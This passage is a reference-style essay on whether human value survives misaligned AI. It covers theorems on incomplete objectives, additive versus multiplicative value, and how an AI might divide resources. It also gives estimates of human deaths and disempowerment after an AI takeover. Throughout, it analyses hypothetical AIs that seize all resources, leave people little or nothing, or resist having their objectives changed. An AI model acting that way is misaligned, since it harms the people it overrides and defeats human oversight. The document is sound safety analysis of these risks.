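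The second premise is a stronger assumption. The standard paperclip maximiser always wants more resources and never stops caring about the future. An AI that could get 99% of its possible utility from one solar system would have much less to gain from the rest of the universe. Several AIs might also limit one another. Another commenter in the same discussion thinks that only a system with an overwhelming advantage over everything else could relentlessly optimise one function. Carlsmith is less sure that rivalry would help. If the AIs divided the universe and filled their regions with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks, we would be no better off than with paperclips alone.

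The third premise does not follow from the other two. Suppose that we and the AI each score a million possible futures, and that the scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. The AI's favourite future will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by its scores and about 4.4 by ours. Our own favourite would be about 4.9 above average by our scores. The AI's choice therefore gives us 90% of the improvement that our own choice would, even though the AI searched a million options with values only roughly like ours.

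Nearly all value would be lost only if the AI's scores and ours differed among the highest-scoring futures. This could happen because the things we value compete for resources with the things the AI values, or because the things we value depend on each other, so that losing one destroys the value of the others.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about competition for resources. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but a constraint limits which combinations are possible. A robot's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J < L, and the robot keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

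One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Their utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. Because revenue and engagement are easier to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only those two. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they choose.

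If the robot's changes to the world settle down to a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more and use what this frees up to raise one that its objective mentions. This is not always a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. For utility to fall below any level we care to name, two conditions are enough:

- *No harmless extremes.* For any level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad.
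- *A low floor.* The minimum of at least one omitted attribute is low enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the first condition fails, the robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level, however low the floors are.

A case with two attributes shows what the conditions do. Let x + y be at most 10, and let the robot maximise x. If human utility is x + y, the robot can push y down to −1,000 and raise x to 1,010, and people lose nothing, because each attribute fully makes up for the other. The first condition fails. Now let human utility be

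U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y),

so that each further loss of y hurts more than the last. The best split is 5 and 5, with a utility of −0.013. If y can't go below 0, the robot's choice gives a utility of about −1. If y can go down to −10, it gives about −22,000.

The theorem applies to attributes that an objective omits, not to those it undervalues. Suppose the robot's objective has the same form as human utility, but with a weight of 0.9 on the x term and 0.1 on the y term. The robot then chooses x = 6.1 and y = 3.9, and human utility is −0.022, close to the best possible. An AI with "slightly different values" might give y too little weight or none at all, and in this model only giving it none is disastrous.

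A robot with an incomplete objective need not cause a disaster. If it keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the attributes. People could also update the objective at regular intervals so that it mentions whichever attributes matter most at the time. This guarantees an improvement at each step only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. If the robot might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once, which achieves nothing. Updating the objective while also protecting the omitted attributes would eventually lead to the best possible state. Any method that involves updates needs a robot that lets people change its objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among arguments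 for limiting how hard a system optimises. This fits the recommendation example, where stopping early would have left people better off.

### Does value add up or multiply?

Suppose a good future has ten features, such as conscious beings, variety and friendship, and we score each from 0 to 1. The overall value could be the average of the scores or their product.

| Change from a perfect future | Value as an average | Value as a product |
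|---|---|---|
| One feature falls to 0 | 90% | 0% |
| One feature falls to 0.5 | 95% | 50% |
| All ten features fall to 0.9 | 90% | 35% |

One critic of the fragility thesis thinks human values are more like a phone book than a phone number. A phone number is useless with one digit missing, but a phone book with one number missing is still nearly complete. The critic's reason is that people often lose an interest in fishing or snorkelling and remain much the same.

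In the essay series *Better Futures*, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) favours a rough model in which a future's value is the product of several factors. If five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, their expected average is 0.5, but their expected product is only about 0.03. Only the top 0.1% of futures would reach 0.48. With ten factors, the expected product drops to about 0.001.

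The evidence for treating value as a product of several features is mostly intuitive. Someone whose life goes well in every way except for severe depression may have a wellbeing closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. This suggests that a single flaw can cause a large loss of value. But under a strict product, a life would be worthless if any one feature fell to zero, and few people would say this of a life without, for example, friendship.

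Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the product, since *Value is Fragile* allows that some losses would leave much of the value intact. We can represent this with a mixed formula in which two essential features multiply the average of the other eight:

V = f₁ × f₂ × (f₃ + … + f₁₀)/8.

If an AI shares nine of our ten values, we can say little about how much value would survive unless we also know which one is missing. Losing f₁ reduces the value to zero if f₁ measures whether anyone is conscious, while losing f₇ leaves 87.5% if f₇ measures humour.

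### Overlap without a perfect match

If a person and an AI each have one true set of values, the two sets will almost certainly differ, and then no part of the AI cares about the person's true values. Quintin Pope, who thinks of values as distributions with no single true version, replies that two distributions can overlap a great deal without being identical.

A critic objected that values vary in many ways at once, which makes overlap much less likely. For example, two bell curves of equal width, with centres one standard deviation apart, share 62% of their area. If values vary along ten independent dimensions and differ by one standard deviation on each, the overlap falls to 11%. With a hundred, it is less than one in a million.

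Pope agrees that overlap is harder to achieve in many dimensions, but thinks it is still easier than matching two sets of exact points. A small overlap might also be enough. If an AI divides resources roughly in proportion to how strongly it holds each value, even a weakly held value gets a lot, because the universe is large, and keeping some people alive takes few resources.

The same overlap between the AI's values and human values can leave people with a tenth of the universe or with nothing, depending on how the AI divides resources among its values. Pope also expects the parts of a sufficiently rational system to agree on a joint plan that makes the system act as though it had a utility function. If that function is a weighted sum and the returns to resources are linear, a weakly held value gets nothing. It would do better if the parts had to bargain and each could refuse a bad deal.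 Pope's reply shows that an imperfect match can be worth something, but it doesn't establish how much.

### Values that steer a search

Alex Turner challenges the way the fragility argument imagines optimisation by comparing two children. One wants their mother to judge that they are working hard, and the other wants to work hard. The first child has a reason to look for anything that would earn a good judgement, including ways to fool her. Her judgement would make this child work hard only if it were right about every plan the child could think of. The second child has no reason to fool her, because fooling her isn't working hard.

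According to Turner, the argument wrongly treats every AI like the first child. A value influences which plans an agent thinks of and pursues, and this influence does not have to be perfect. A person's love of sweets may consist of thousands of small influences, such as reaching for a sweet in plain view or salivating when someone mentions one. The person would still love sweets without a few of them. An AI that wants diamonds and can predict its own thinking would avoid looking for plans that would make it overestimate the number of diamonds, since those plans produce fewer diamonds.

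Turner accepts that any agent that picks the plan with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one it has overestimated, but argues that the size of the overestimate depends on how the agent searches for plans. Suppose all plans are equally good and the errors in the agent's estimates follow a bell curve. On average, the agent overestimates the best-looking of ten plans by 1.5 standard deviations, and the best-looking of a million by 4.9. An agent that deliberately designs plans to exploit errors in its own estimates could overestimate its chosen plan by far more.

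In Turner's own sketch, a diamond-seeking planner still repeatedly changes its plan, keeping the changes it predicts will lead to more diamonds, until it finds no further improvement. The planner can avoid errors it foresees, but its search may favour errors it doesn't foresee.

A bigger limitation is that Turner's reply covers mistakes about things the AI values but does not help with things it doesn't value at all. Turner accepts that a diamond-seeking AI that never fools itself still has no use for people. In a later exchange, Turner rejected the idea that an AI's values have to withstand a search for their own flaws, but found it plausible that how well an AI treats people could depend on many details of how its kindness affects its decisions. That would also be a form of fragility, even if the AI is not a maximiser.

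### An AI that cares a little about what humans value

To compare the models, suppose an AI gives a weight of 0.9 to something alien and 0.1 to exactly what humans value. It controls all the resources and can divide them as it likes. Resources used for one purpose contribute nothing to the other. The calculations for this example are original to this reference.

Let x be the share that goes to human values. An AI that maximises a weighted sum chooses x to maximise

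0.9 A(1 − x) + 0.1 H(x),

where A and H are the returns it gets from each use of resources. If both returns are linear, moving one unit of resources to human values gains 0.1 and loses 0.9, so x = 0. The result would be the same with a weight of 0.49. If both returns are logarithmic, the first units devoted to any purpose matter enormously, and the best choice is x = 0.1. Square-root returns are in between, with x = 1/82, or about 1.2%.

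An agent with a fixed utility function can therefore leave human values nothing, a little or a tenth of everything. The other models divide resources for different reasons:

- *A utility drawn once.* If the AI draws one of its two utility functions at random before an irreversible choice, human values have a one-in-ten chance of getting everything. If it makes a separate draw for each of many star systems, they get about a tenth of the systems. But if the AI keeps redrawing and only the alien use is irreversible, they lose 90% of what they have left at every draw.
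- *A lexicographic ordering.* The weights no longer matter. If human values come first, they get everything. If they come second, they get nothing, unless the alien goal needs only part of the resources, in which case they get the rest.
- *Incomplete preferences.* If the AI requires its two utility functions to agree, it has no preference between any two divisions, since each gain for one side is a loss for the other. It may choose any share from none to all. An AI that leaves things as they are whenever it has no preference would let people keep what they already have.
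- *Influences that depend on context.* The result depends on what is active when the AI divides the resources. If it does so while solving an engineering problem with no people involved, its concern for people may play no part.
- *A disposition.* An AI that firmly refuses to take what belongs to people would also leave them what they have, whatever weight it gave to their values. It might still claim every other galaxy for itself.

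How good these divisions are for us depends on how quickly people's values are satisfied. The table compares two possibilities. In one, value is proportional to resources. In the other, it follows

V(x) = 1.001x/(x + 0.001),

which gives about half the possible value for a share of one in a thousand, and 99% for a share of a tenth.

| How the AI decides | Share for human values | Value kept if value is linear in resources | Value kept if a small share nearly satisfies it |
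|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, linear returns | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted sum, linear returns on the alien goal, H = V | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Weighted sum, square-root returns | 1.2% | 1.2% | 93% |
| Weighted sum, logarithmic returns | 10% | 10% | 99% |
| One draw, irreversible choice | All or nothing | 10% on average | 10% on average |
| Separate draw for each of many star systems | About 10% | 10% | 99% |
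| Lexicographic, human values first | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lexicographic, alien goal first and never satisfied | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Incomplete preferences | Any | Any | Any |
| Influences that depend on context | Depends on what is active | Depends on what is active | Depends on what is active |

If value is linear in resources, a guaranteed tenth of them is worth the same on average as a one-in-ten chance of getting them all. If a small share nearly satisfies people, the guaranteed tenth is worth almost ten times as much as the chance. Someone with easily satisfied values should therefore worry much more about AIs that make a single random choice than about AIs that compromise.

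In the second row of the table, the AI has one fixed utility function, gives human values only a tenth of the weight and always wants more of the alien thing, yet people keep 91% of the possible value. The AI's concern for human values levels off as those values do, so the first 1% of resources does more good when spent on them than on anything else. In this kind of case, avoiding fragility doesn't require giving up the utility function.

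These results assume that the AI puts its 0.1 weight on exactly what humans value. If value is a product of ten features and the AI gets each of them 90% right, its tenth of the resources does only 35% as much good, so with linear value the total falls from 10% to 3.5%. If the AI misses an essential feature, the total is zero whatever the share. The calculation also assumes that the alien use of resources is harmless. If that use created suffering, the harm could outweigh the good done with a small share.

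### Estimates of what would remain

No one has measured how much value an AI would preserve, so the available estimates are judgements. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half the people alive would die on average, and human extinction would be about 25% likely.

The main reason to expect survivors is that an AI would need very few of its resources to keep people alive. Doing so would probably delay its industrial expansion by less than a month, and so use up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Redwood Research gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to do this, either because it cares a little or because others would reward it. There is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or is racing against rivals.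 That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Many people could still die in the takeover itself.

A commenter put the chance that the AI would care even a little at 10% to 15%, and the chance that training would produce such concern at about 1%. In the commenter's example of a small concern, the AI loses one unit of utility for killing a person, gains 10 for letting humans have a star, and gains 1,000 for using the star itself. This AI would slow its expansion to spare eight billion people, but it would never give them a star. In this case of a weighted sum with linear returns, people survive but human values get almost nothing else.

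These numbers are about survival. MacAskill estimates value directly, but only for futures in which humanity avoids both extinction and an AI takeover. He puts the chance of such a future at over 80%, and its expected value at less than 10% of the best feasible. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing the risk of catastrophe would add 2% of the best feasible value, while perfecting the futures in which we survive would add 72%.

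If value is linear in resources, an AI that devoted a tenth of all resources perfectly to human values would do as well as MacAskill expects people to do with all of them. His estimate is low because people could also make serious mistakes, such as mistreating digital minds, misunderstanding what makes a life go well, or letting whoever reaches space first claim its resources.

The low estimate is open to challenge. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from the same series, argues that the rarity of great futures among possible ones doesn't by itself show that a great future is very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aimed to make them. People might also aim for good futures, or reach them through bargaining. How well either would work is largely a guess.

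### Whether a small share would be a catastrophe

Some people would regard survival on a small share of resources as a catastrophe in itself. The view that value is linear in resources supports their judgment. MacAskill notes that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on that view even an ideal society throughout the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

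Other views would be much easier to satisfy. In one of MacAskill's illustrations, a "common-sense utopia", roughly our own society with abundance and without its worst flaws, has a value of 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on two bounded views. An AI that left people the solar system would have destroyed nearly everything of value on the unbounded view but preserved most of it on the bounded ones.

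MacAskill doubts that many plausible views are so easy to satisfy. If the value of the whole universe has an upper limit, human actions change the total so little that value is again roughly linear in the resources people use. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and the view counts goods and bads separately, using one part in 10²² of the resources for bad ends can lose more than half the achievable value. A small share of resources nearly satisfies a view only if the limit is low and the view subtracts bads from goods before applying it. MacAskill finds such views implausible, partly because they allow a tiny change in the balance of good and bad to turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

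People with different views can gain by trading. Those who want a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way, and those whose values are linear in resources could take the other galaxies. An AI with a linear goal could offer people a similar deal while keeping almost all the resources. This would satisfy the first group but leave the second with almost nothing. Threats could also spoil such bargains, if one side gains by promising to create things the other considers terrible.

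Another objection to a small share does not depend on linear value. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* accepts that a superintelligence that kept humanity alive might provide for people as well as their share of resources allowed. But that limit would be permanent, and people could never grow to the level of the most powerful AIs. Someone who thinks one galaxy is plenty may still object, especially if the AI could take the galaxy back. The share in the 0.9/0.1 calculation measures only how much goes to human values, not who controls it. If people value running their own affairs, an AI that gave them one galaxy permanently could leave them better off than one that managed ten on their behalf.
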